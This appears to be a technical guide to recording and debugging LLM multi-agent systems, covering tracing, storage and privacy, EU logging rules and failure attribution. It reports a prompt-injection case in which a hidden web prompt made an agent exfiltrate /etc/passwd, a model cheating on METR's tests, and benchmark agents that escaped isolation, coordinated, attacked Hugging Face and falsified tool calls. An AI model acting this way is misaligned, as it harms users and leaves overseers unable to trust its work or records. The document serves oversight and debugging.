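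The proxy's extra network hop adds a little delay, but depending on the proxy is a bigger drawback. If it fails, every agent behind it stops working. It also handles every prompt, and often the keys to the provider's service, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. Unless the network blocks direct connections to the provider, an agent program can bypass the proxy and go unrecorded.

### Recording from the operating system

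Every program needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a recorder attached there does not depend on the agent's framework or language. But the recorder has to match thousands of low-level events to the model's decisions.

AgentSight, the tool built by Zheng and colleagues, does this with eBPF, a technology that runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. It collects two streams of data:

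1. The *intent stream* contains prompts and model responses. Model traffic is encrypted, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. It reads outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption.
2. The *action stream* contains system events, such as opened files, network connections and started programs. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

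AgentSight then joins the streams using three signals. It traces each child process back to the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in the system events. A second language model then reads the joined record and explains anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues write that these signals "definitively establish" causal relationships. This is too strong, because two agents can receive responses in the same half second, and a script can wait a minute before it sends data. In the two-agent program, both agents run in one process, so only the text of the prompts, not the process, can distinguish them.

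In the first of the paper's three case studies, a coding agent had to build a C project whose README file led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, to another server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high attack score. A framework callback might have recorded the same theft as an ordinary build command.

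In the second case, a CrewAI agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and AgentSight's second model identified the loop. In the third, six Claude Code subagents worked on one software project. The joined trace had 3,153 events and showed agents waiting for each other and retrying because they had locked the same files. A recorder in one agent's framework would have missed the cause of those delays.

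These cases show that the joined record can expose such problems, but not how often it would. Zheng and colleagues do not report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate on harmless runs.

They measured the overhead on three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
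| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, which Zheng and colleagues summarise as "less than 3%". The measurement is rough because a model's response time can easily vary by a second between runs, and the whole difference in the code-writing task is 1.1 seconds. The paper doesn't give the spread across the three repetitions or the price of the second model's analysis.

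AgentSight also needs administrator rights on the agent's computer. If a program uses an encryption library that AgentSight has no probe for, the intent stream is empty. AgentSight does not capture calculations inside a process or actions on other computers, such as the call from OpenAI's interface to the mail server.

For the two-agent program, the four attachment points would record the following:

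| What happened | Framework | Patched libraries | Proxy | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model requested `web_search` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `web_search` contacted a search engine | No | If a patch covers its library | No | Yes |
| ResearchAgent handed over to OpsAgent | Yes | In the model's output | In the model's output | In the model's output |
| The program opened `memory.db` | If the framework reports it | If a patch covers the database library | No | Yes, but not which messages it read |
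| The mail server accepted the email | In OpenAI's response | In OpenAI's response | In OpenAI's response | In OpenAI's response |

For this program, the SDK's trace and a patch for the search library record nearly everything of interest. An agent that runs shell commands also needs a recorder in the operating system. No attachment point in the table provides independent evidence about the email.

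### Carrying the trace identifier along

Within one process, the recording library keeps track of the current span and makes it the parent of the next one. Between processes, the program has to pass the identifiers on. The risk-management company Kovrr explains that this step, called context propagation, links a span in one service to a span in another. In web requests, OpenTelemetry normally uses a header named `traceparent`, which contains the trace identifier and the identifier of the calling span.

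Suppose that the developer moves OpsAgent to its own server, and ResearchAgent sends it tasks through a queue. If the queue messages contain no trace identifier, the recorder on the second server starts a new trace:

```
trace 7f3a
invoke_workflow
└─ invoke_agent ResearchAgent
   ├─ chat gpt-4o
   ├─ execute_tool web_search
   ├─ chat gpt-4o
   └─ handoff to OpsAgent

trace c41e
invoke_agent OpsAgent            (no parent)
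├─ chat gpt-4o
├─ approval send_email
├─ execute_tool send_email
└─ chat gpt-4o
```

The traces still contain all the agents' steps, but an analyst who starts from the email cannot follow it back to the web search. The observed topology has two unconnected agents, and OpsAgent seems to have acted without a request. The analyst could match the traces by time if there were one run a day, but would be guessing at 50 runs a minute, although a shared session name or message hash might still show which traces belong together.

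The llmmas-otel recorder attaches the trace context to each message between agents and restores it on receipt. The trace identifier belongs in the message's outer fields rather than its text, because a model that summarises the text for the next agent could drop the identifier or change a digit.

Waiting for a person's approval can also break a trace. The program may save its state and stop while it waits, and another process may resume the run the next morning. The saved state therefore has to include the trace identifier and the current span.

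Outside services can also leave gaps in the record. According to TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP include client and server spans and context propagation. A mail server that supports them can therefore add its own spans to the tree. In the example, this works only if OpenAI's interface passes on the identifier and the server's operator shares the resulting spans.

The opposite fault, which is harder to notice, occurs if OpsAgent's server reuses the identifier from its first task for later ones. The spans of many runs then end up in a single tree, with emails under unrelated requests. The server should clear the identifier after each task and read a new one from the next message.

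## Deciding what to store, for how long and who may read it

A full recording of Tuesday's run contains Alice's address, the text of her email and everything the session held from earlier runs. An investigator may need all of it if Alice complains, but anyone else who can open the trace can read it too. In long runs, the stored prompts also take up far more space than the conversation. The developer must therefore decide how much text to keep, from which runs, for how long, and who can read or change it.

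### Full text, redacted text, or a preview and a hash

OpenTelemetry's conventions make tool arguments and results opt-in, like messages and instructions. A default trace therefore shows that OpsAgent called `send_email`, but not who the email was for. The OpenAI SDK's tracing stores tool outputs by default, so a developer should check what a recorder stores before using it with real customers.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to store the text. The recorder can write it onto the spans, which suits test environments and trace stores that comply with privacy rules. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends putting large or sensitive text in separate storage, with only a reference on the span. The company can then let developers see the spans without letting them read customers' messages.

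Redaction replaces names, addresses and passwords with labels. It works best if the same value always gets the same label, so that `alice@example.com` becomes, say, `PERSON_1` in the request, the draft and the tool call. An investigator can then see that the email went to the person named in the request. If every address becomes `[EMAIL]`, a wrong recipient looks the same as the right one. Redaction software also misses some sensitive values, such as a password without a recognisable format in a tool's error message.

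The safest time to redact text is before it leaves the agent program. OpenTelemetry allows recording libraries to offer a hook for this, a function that receives the text first and can change it. The hook should run even if the developer has switched off the text fields or the recorder discards the run, so a hook that uploads prompts could keep uploading them after the developer thinks recording has stopped.

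Storing a short preview and a hash, as Seyedghorban and colleagues do in llmmas-otel, takes little space, but even the first line of an email may contain a name and a diagnosis. A plain hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret value, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

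The choice determines which questions an investigator can answer later:

| Later question | Full text | Redacted text with consistent labels | Preview and hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the mail server get the text that the person approved? | Yes | Yes, except for changes that the redaction hides | Yes, if the hashes match |
| Did the email repeat a sentence from a web page? | Yes | Usually | Only if the previews include the sentence |
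| Which address did the email go to? | Yes | No | Only if the preview includes it |
| Would different instructions have prevented the mistake? | The developer can rerun the model call | The developer can rerun it, but the labels may change the output | No |
| Which traces contain a password that has leaked? | A search finds them | A search finds copies that the redaction missed | Only if the preview includes it |

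### Why stored prompts grow so fast

A model call includes the whole conversation so far, so a recorder that saves every prompt saves the early messages again and again. Suppose that a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, each a few characters long). The first prompt has 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 100,000. Together they have

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050,000 tokens.

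Storing only what each step adds takes 100,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.4 MB instead of 20 MB. The gap widens in longer runs because the total for full prompts grows with the square of the number of steps. A run of 200 steps would need 20.1 million tokens for full prompts and 200,000 for the additions.

An analyst can only rebuild each prompt from the additions if the program never changes earlier messages. Many programs shorten or summarise old messages to save money, and the rebuilt prompt would then contain text that the model did not receive. A more robust method stores each distinct message once, under its hash, and keeps an ordered list of hashes for each model call. In the example, the lists contain 5,050 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 0.16 MB. If the program replaces ten old messages with a summary, the next list contains the summary's hash in place of the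 ten old ones.

This method also makes deletion easier. If Alice's address arrives in the first of the 100 steps, a log of full prompts contains at least 100 copies of it. When each message is stored once, the developer only has to delete the original message and any later messages that repeat the address. The developer can also store instructions and tool definitions once, because they usually stay the same from call to call.

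### Keeping only some runs

Sampling means keeping the traces of only some runs, chosen either when each run starts (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling).

Head sampling adds little overhead because the recorder does no work for the runs it skips. If it selects runs at random, the stored traces are also representative of ordinary use. But it selects them before anything has gone wrong, so it discards failures at the same rate as successes. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a day, ten of them fail in the same way, and the recorder keeps 5% of runs. The chance that it keeps none of the ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

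The decision also has to cover the whole run. If OpsAgent has its own server and each server independently keeps its records of 5% of runs, only one run in 400 has a complete trace. The usual solution is to base the decision on the trace identifier, so that both servers keep the same runs.

With tail sampling, the recorder can keep every run that raised an error, cost too much or ended in a rejected approval, along with a random share of the rest. It can miss failures that meet none of these criteria. If OpsAgent emails the wrong Alice and the mail server accepts the message, every span has the status "ok", and the recorder keeps the trace only if it falls in the random share.

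Tail sampling also requires the recorder to hold all the spans until the run ends. Tuesday's run spent 242 seconds waiting for a person, so a recorder that decided after one minute whether to keep the trace would have done so before the approval and the email. A run caught in an endless loop never ends, so the recorder needs a time limit after which it keeps the trace.

Both methods can also discard Monday's trace even when it contains the cause of a strange email on Tuesday. Sampling by session instead of by run avoids this, because the recorder keeps either all of a session's runs or none.

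Moshkovich and Zeltyn also suggest, but do not test, "anomaly-triggered escalation", which presumably means recording in more detail once something looks wrong. The recorder would have little detail about the steps before the alarm unless it held recent text in memory. For actions that matter, such as sent emails and approvals, it is safer to keep a small record of every run and sample only the bulky text.

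### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The two-agent program would probably not be high-risk if it were used to send notices, but it probably would be if an employer used it to filter job applications.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. A substantial modification is a change not foreseen in the original conformity assessment that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A log of the mail server's tool list could help people spot one, for example if the operator adds a tool that deletes files.

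Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not state whether logs must include prompts or tool results.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 19*, providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, must keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have a similar duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Their minimum is also six months, according to the privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps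 SMEs will miss*. IAPP adds that companies often have retention policies but no proof that these cover the AI system.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Omnibus and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set new dates without rewriting the three articles:

| High-risk system | Logging and log-keeping duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
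| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products where product law gives equivalent protection.

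The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to retain data and documents. These systems include many whose provider also developed the underlying model. A program that automatically deletes old traces therefore needs a way to suspend deletion.

A company can keep its logs for six months without keeping every prompt that long, if the remaining record still serves the purposes in Article 12. Whether it does depends on the system. A list of tool calls may show that an agent used a forbidden tool, but not why it rejected a job applicant.

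### Who can change the record

An agent that can write to its own log may be able to change the record, as may the program's developers, the trace store's administrators and anyone who steals their passwords. Append-only storage reduces this risk by allowing records to be added but not changed or deleted. The agent program should have permission only to add records, and someone who doesn't run the agent should control the storage settings.

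A hash chain makes changes visible. Each record *r*ᵢ gets a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

If someone changes the approval in Tuesday's trace from "rejected" to "approved", that record's hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. But a person who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate all the hashes, or delete the last few records and leave a valid chain. The recorder should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. If someone later rewrites the records covered by that hash, the log will no longer match it. Records added since the last hash was sent can still be changed or deleted without detection.

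A record can be false even if it is protected against modification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish this protection from the way the record was produced. An agent that controls the recorder can add a false entry without breaking the chain, or act without recording it. Comparing the program's own log with the records of a proxy or an operating-system recorder can reveal missing entries.

### Who can read it

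A trace can expose data to people who could not otherwise see it. A developer with no account on the mail system can read Alice's email in the arguments of `send_email`. The access rules for the full text should therefore be at least as strict as those for the most sensitive system the agent uses, and the store should log who opens which trace.

Agents count as readers too. If ResearchAgent can search old traces, an instruction hidden in a web page it read last month can reach its model again today. The instruction can also reach a language model that analyses traces for suspicious behaviour, as AgentSight's second model does. The analysing model should have no tools that can do harm. If it belongs to an outside provider, the company is also sending that provider the text of the traces.

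For the two-agent program, a reasonable plan might look like this:

| Record | Which runs | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans without text, with keyed hashes | All | 12 months | Developers |
| Approvals and sent emails, in append-only storage | All | 12 months | Auditors and named investigators |
| Prompts and results, with passwords removed | Failed runs and 5% of sessions | 30 days, or until an investigation ends | Named investigators |
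| The mail server's tool list | Each new version | As long as any span refers to it | Developers |

Under this plan, the company has a record of every email, but it can fully explain a strange one only if it kept the text and someone asks within 30 days. If complaints usually arrive later, the company should keep the text longer.

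## Locating a failure in recorded trajectories

Suppose that someone runs the two-agent program again on Friday with the same request, and Alice replies that the update in her email is a month old. The company kept the full text of the run, so a developer can read it:

| Step | Who acted | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResearchAgent | A call to `web_search` with the query "product updates" |
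| 2 | `web_search` | Three pages, all dated last month |
| 3 | ResearchAgent | The sentence "This week's update is version 2.1" and a handoff to OpsAgent |
| 4 | OpsAgent | A call to `send_email` that repeats the sentence |
| 5 | J. Smith | Approval |
| 6 | Mail server | "Accepted" |
| 7 | OpsAgent | A final answer that Alice has been notified |

The developer can diagnose the failure in four steps:

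1. Establish the outcome by checking whether the run achieved what the user asked for.
2. Find the first step after which the run could no longer succeed, and any earlier error that led to it.
3. Name the responsible agent and the cause.
4. Test the explanation by replaying the run with the suspected step changed.

### Establishing the outcome

Every span in Friday's trace has the status "ok", and the agent reports success in its final answer. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that completing a task is not the same as succeeding at it. A coding agent can finish building a program that is still full of bugs. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's report, here the real release date of version 2.1.

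The opposite mistake is to accept a passed test that the agent cheated on. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, met this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. The trade publication R&D World gives the three results that METR got from the same runs:

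| How METR counted runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. According to Transformer, leaving out the cheating runs also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate may be too high, if METR missed some of the cheating, or too low, if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

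### From the symptom back to the cause

Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

*i*\* = min { *i* : the run succeeds if the agent's action at step *i* is corrected }.

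On Friday, steps 1 and 3 qualify. At step 1, a query that included the date could have found this week's update. At step 3, ResearchAgent's model could still have responded to the dates on the pages by searching again. Step 4 does not qualify, although it produced the wrong email. OpsAgent has no search tool and cannot hand control back, so the most it could have done was decline to send the email. The developer learns of these limits from the source code, since the trajectory records only what OpsAgent did.

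The decisive error is therefore step 1, but the run could still have succeeded until step 3. To tell the two steps apart, a developer can estimate *p*ₜ, the chance that the run succeeds if the agents continue from the state after step *t*. In Friday's run, *p* might be 90% at the start, 30% after step 1 and zero after step 3. The first large drop shows where the failure began, and the drop to zero shows when it became certain.

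The visible error often comes later than its cause because agents copy each other's mistakes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes how an early error can pass through plans, messages and tool calls before the run visibly fails. Later steps can amplify the error or partly make up for it.

A developer can trace a false statement back by searching for the earliest span that contains it. Searching for "version 2.1" leads from the email to the handoff, then to the search results, whose dates contradict the claim, and finally to the query. Omissions are harder to find because they leave no wrong text to search for. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied agents on tasks in a simulated online shop where some of the necessary information was in images. In 17 of the 33 failures on those tasks, the agent never opened an image.

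A language model can also do the search. *BLADE* (2026) lists three basic strategies: give the model the whole trajectory at once, go through it step by step, or use binary search. In a binary search, the model repeatedly picks the half of the remaining steps that contains the error, so 100 steps take about seven questions. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and an error in the first half may be recognisable only from a result in the second.

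Once the developer has found the faulty step, the agent responsible is usually obvious. Here it is ResearchAgent, although OpsAgent wrote the email. The cause is less clear. The model generated a poor query, but its instructions were only to "look things up", and the developer could have made `web_search` put the newest pages first. Wang, Pei and colleagues also count faults that arise before a run starts, such as incomplete instructions or badly defined roles. The trajectory shows the effects of these faults, but the developer has to look for the cause in the version of the source code that produced the run.

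### Testing the explanation by replay

The developer now suspects that the query caused the failure. Rerunning the whole task with a better query would be a weak test, because the new run could differ from Friday's for other reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends keeping everything before the suspected step fixed and changing only that step. For Friday's run, the test would go like this:

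1. Restore the conversation and the session to their state just before step 1.
2. Replace the query with "product updates this week" and the date.
3. Let the same model continue from there several times, with a stand-in for the mail server that records emails without sending them.
4. Do the same with the original query.
5. Compare how often the two versions succeed.

Canale and Soulis call the runs with the original action the placebo. With *k* continuations of each kind, and *Y* equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the effect of the correction is

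(1/*k*) Σ *Y*(corrected) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(original).

The placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, researchers could have credited those successes to a worthless diagnosis.

One of their cases shows how replay separates good diagnoses from bad ones. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It finished after 44 steps, but an automatic check of the final state rejected the email to the customer as missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each read the trajectory and proposed one replacement action:

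| Proposed change | Models | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

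The last proposal made things worse, because the check had found nothing wrong with the refunds.

Five continuations is a small sample. If looking up the order at step 34 had no effect, all three successes would still fall in the changed group by chance one time in 12. The equivalent chance for the best emails is one in 42. A developer who plans to change a program because of one replay should run more than five continuations.

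A successful replay shows that the change works, but not that it addresses the earliest cause of the failure. Canale and Soulis make this point about their own score. A better email at step 43 repaired the run, but the agent might write the same poor email next time unless someone finds out why it wrote the first one.

Some runs can't be replayed faithfully, because the search engine may later return different pages or the provider may have withdrawn the model. Wang, Sun and colleagues name irreversible actions, outside dependencies and cost as the main obstacles to replay, and they found few diagnosis methods that test their explanations by intervening in a run. DoVer does this by changing a suspected message or plan and rerunning the rest of the workflow. SymTrace rebuilds a run up to a chosen point and then applies a correction. AGDebugger lets a developer manually edit the message history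 of a multi-agent run and continue from there.

If replay is impossible but the developer can still repeat the task, FAMAS offers a weaker test. It runs the same task many times and gives each agent and action a suspicion score based on the runs in which it appears. An action that appears mostly in failed runs is a likely cause of the failure, but it could instead be a side effect of the real cause.

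### How well people find the step

People agree fairly well on where a run went wrong, but less so on long runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators read each of 486 failed trajectories and marked the critical step. The trajectories came from two benchmarks, τ²-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

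| | τ²-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 400 | 86 |
| Average number of steps | 29.3 | 119.7 |
| Kappa for the critical step | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Trajectories with a usable majority label | 98.2% | 91.9% |

Agreement among annotators doesn't prove they were right, since nobody replayed the runs with the marked step corrected. Annotators also couldn't agree on a step in 8% of long coding runs, so a model marked wrong for disagreeing with a label may not have made a mistake.

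### How well models find it

Two datasets from 2025 started most of this work. TRAIL marks errors in agents' execution traces. Who&When has 184 failed runs, 126 from the multi-agent system CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). Each record contains the task, the full conversation, the correct answer, and a label for the responsible agent and step (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026).

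Researchers usually report two scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the share of runs in which a method identifies the exact step, and agent accuracy as the share in which it identifies the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve, since in the two-agent program a random guess would be right half the time.

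Canale and Soulis describe the step accuracies reported on Who&When as low. Those results are now outdated because both the models and the methods have changed. *DeFA* (2026) links each step to the earlier steps it drew on and the later ones it affected. With GLM-5.2, it identified the exact step in 52.7% of failures in its first test.

Who&When is also small, so researchers have built larger datasets by putting errors into runs on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro did this. They took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. The label is therefore correct by construction. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro and two other benchmarks, Aegis and AFTraj:

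| Dataset | Failed runs | Origin of the errors | What a method has to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | The agents' own | Agent and step |
| TRAJDEBUG's benchmark | 486 | The agents' own | Critical step |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Injected | Agent, step and type of error |
| Aegis | 9,533 | Injected | All faulty agents |
| AFTraj (test set) | 163 | 108 injected, 55 the agents' own | First faulty turn |
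| ReplayRCA | 62 | The agents' own | A correction that works in replay |

Scores on injected errors are higher. In *DeFA*'s comparison on the text runs of Who&When Pro, a model that reads step by step identified the exact step in 66% to 72% of cases, and *DeFA* did better. *DeFA* identified the type of error less often, in 34% to 41% of cases.

Xu and Gao show that a method may score high on such a benchmark without diagnosing the failure. They trained a word-counting classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot compare a claim with an earlier result. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent in Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of them.

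Part of the explanation is that the injection leaves a trace. ALFAgent's records contain no reasoning text after the faulty step, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. A company that bought such a model for its benchmark score would get poor diagnoses of its own agents' failures.

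On AFTraj, a method's overall score depends heavily on the mix of injected errors and errors the agents made themselves. A classifier that reads only the current turn and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the agents' own, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The score on the agents' own errors is the one that matters for debugging a deployed agent. On Aegis, blaming every agent scored almost as well as GPT-4.1 (49.2% against 50.0%) on a measure that gives partial credit. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

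The replay test of Canale and Soulis uses no labels. Each of 13 models got 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and could change one action per run. Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest gain, 32.3 points, which rose to 47.4 when it could reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five runs that no model repaired.

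Agreeing with others about the faulty step was a different skill from repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of the runs, but came eighth in repairs. Canale and Soulis cite a study by Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Always choosing the last step did badly in the replay test, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

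For a developer, a model's answer is best treated as a list of candidate steps to check. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same runs twice, it named the same step in only 74% of them. Asking several times and replaying each candidate takes more computation, but replay can rule out a wrong candidate, which asking again can't do. The scores also apply only when the outcome is already known, because the prompt told each model that the run had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6 when it followed the same runs as they unfolded, without knowing the outcome. Three other models showed no clear difference.

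### Reading about 1,300 trajectories after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

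The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

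OpenAI found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts can show how agents carried out the attack, but not what share of the agents on the board joined it, because the search left out most agents that didn't join. OpenAI later searched for any contact with the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

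To check how complete their dataset was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the main board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the dataset contained a little over 90% of that activity. The check did not cover the agents' communication elsewhere, which METR believes was a small share of the total.

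By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators pieced together a story that no single transcript contained:

- On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started the main board to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined.
- About 1,200 agents took part by 13 July. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.
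- One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.
- By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The attack was the visible failure, but it began three days earlier in other agents' runs. An analyst who read only the transcript of an agent that joined on 11 July would see when that agent decided to take part, but not where the plan came from.

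METR's account of the cause has not passed the fourth step of the diagnosis. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not replay any of those runs, for example with a solvable task in place of an impossible one. Their work did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Because there was so much text, the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model usage. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so one summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6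 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model misrepresented some of what it read.

The records were not fully reliable. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign that an agent had deleted messages or altered old logs, but could not rule this out. One reason is that OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had broken into some of OpenAI's systems.

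Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published a technical report on its internal investigation on the same day. The two accounts do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and OpenAI supplied the data that METR analysed and could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

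## Estimating what a set of recorded runs has missed

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could estimate how much of the message board's activity their transcripts covered because they had a copy of the board to check against. A developer with a folder of traces from the two-agent program may have no second record, and the folder can be incomplete in three ways:

| What is missing | Example | Test |
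|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that no run contained | Nobody has refused an email yet | Calculate how common it could still be |
| Events that the recorder missed | An email went out but has no span | Compare the spans with an independent count |
| Causes that the record does not contain | The trace contains a handoff but no reason for it | Change the suspected cause and replay the run |

Recording more runs helps only with the first of these.

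### Behaviour that no run contained

Suppose that a branch, such as a refused approval, occurs in a share *p* of runs. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A branch that occurs in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 runs. If a program has twenty such branches, 200 runs will on average miss between two and three of them.

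Usually the developer doesn't know *p* and wants to know how large it could be, given that the branch never appeared. The usual answer is the value at which *n* misses in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound. A branch more common than this would have had a more than 95% chance of appearing at least once in *n* runs. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

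In an invented case, a developer records 200 independent runs of the two-agent program. Of these, 150 reach the handoff, and none contains a refused approval:

| Runs counted | *n* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 | Refusals in about 1.5% of all runs |
| Runs that reach the handoff | 150 | Refusals in about 2.0% of runs with a handoff |

The two bounds agree because 2.0% of three quarters of the runs is 1.5% of all runs. For a customer who always asks the agent to notify someone, the developer should use 2.0%, because nearly all of that customer's runs will reach the handoff.

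The second row assumes that OpsAgent requested an email in all 150 runs. If it had answered without requesting one in 30 of them, only 120 runs would have given anyone a chance to refuse, and the bound would be 2.5%. If a test script had approved every email automatically, the runs would contain no evidence about refusals.

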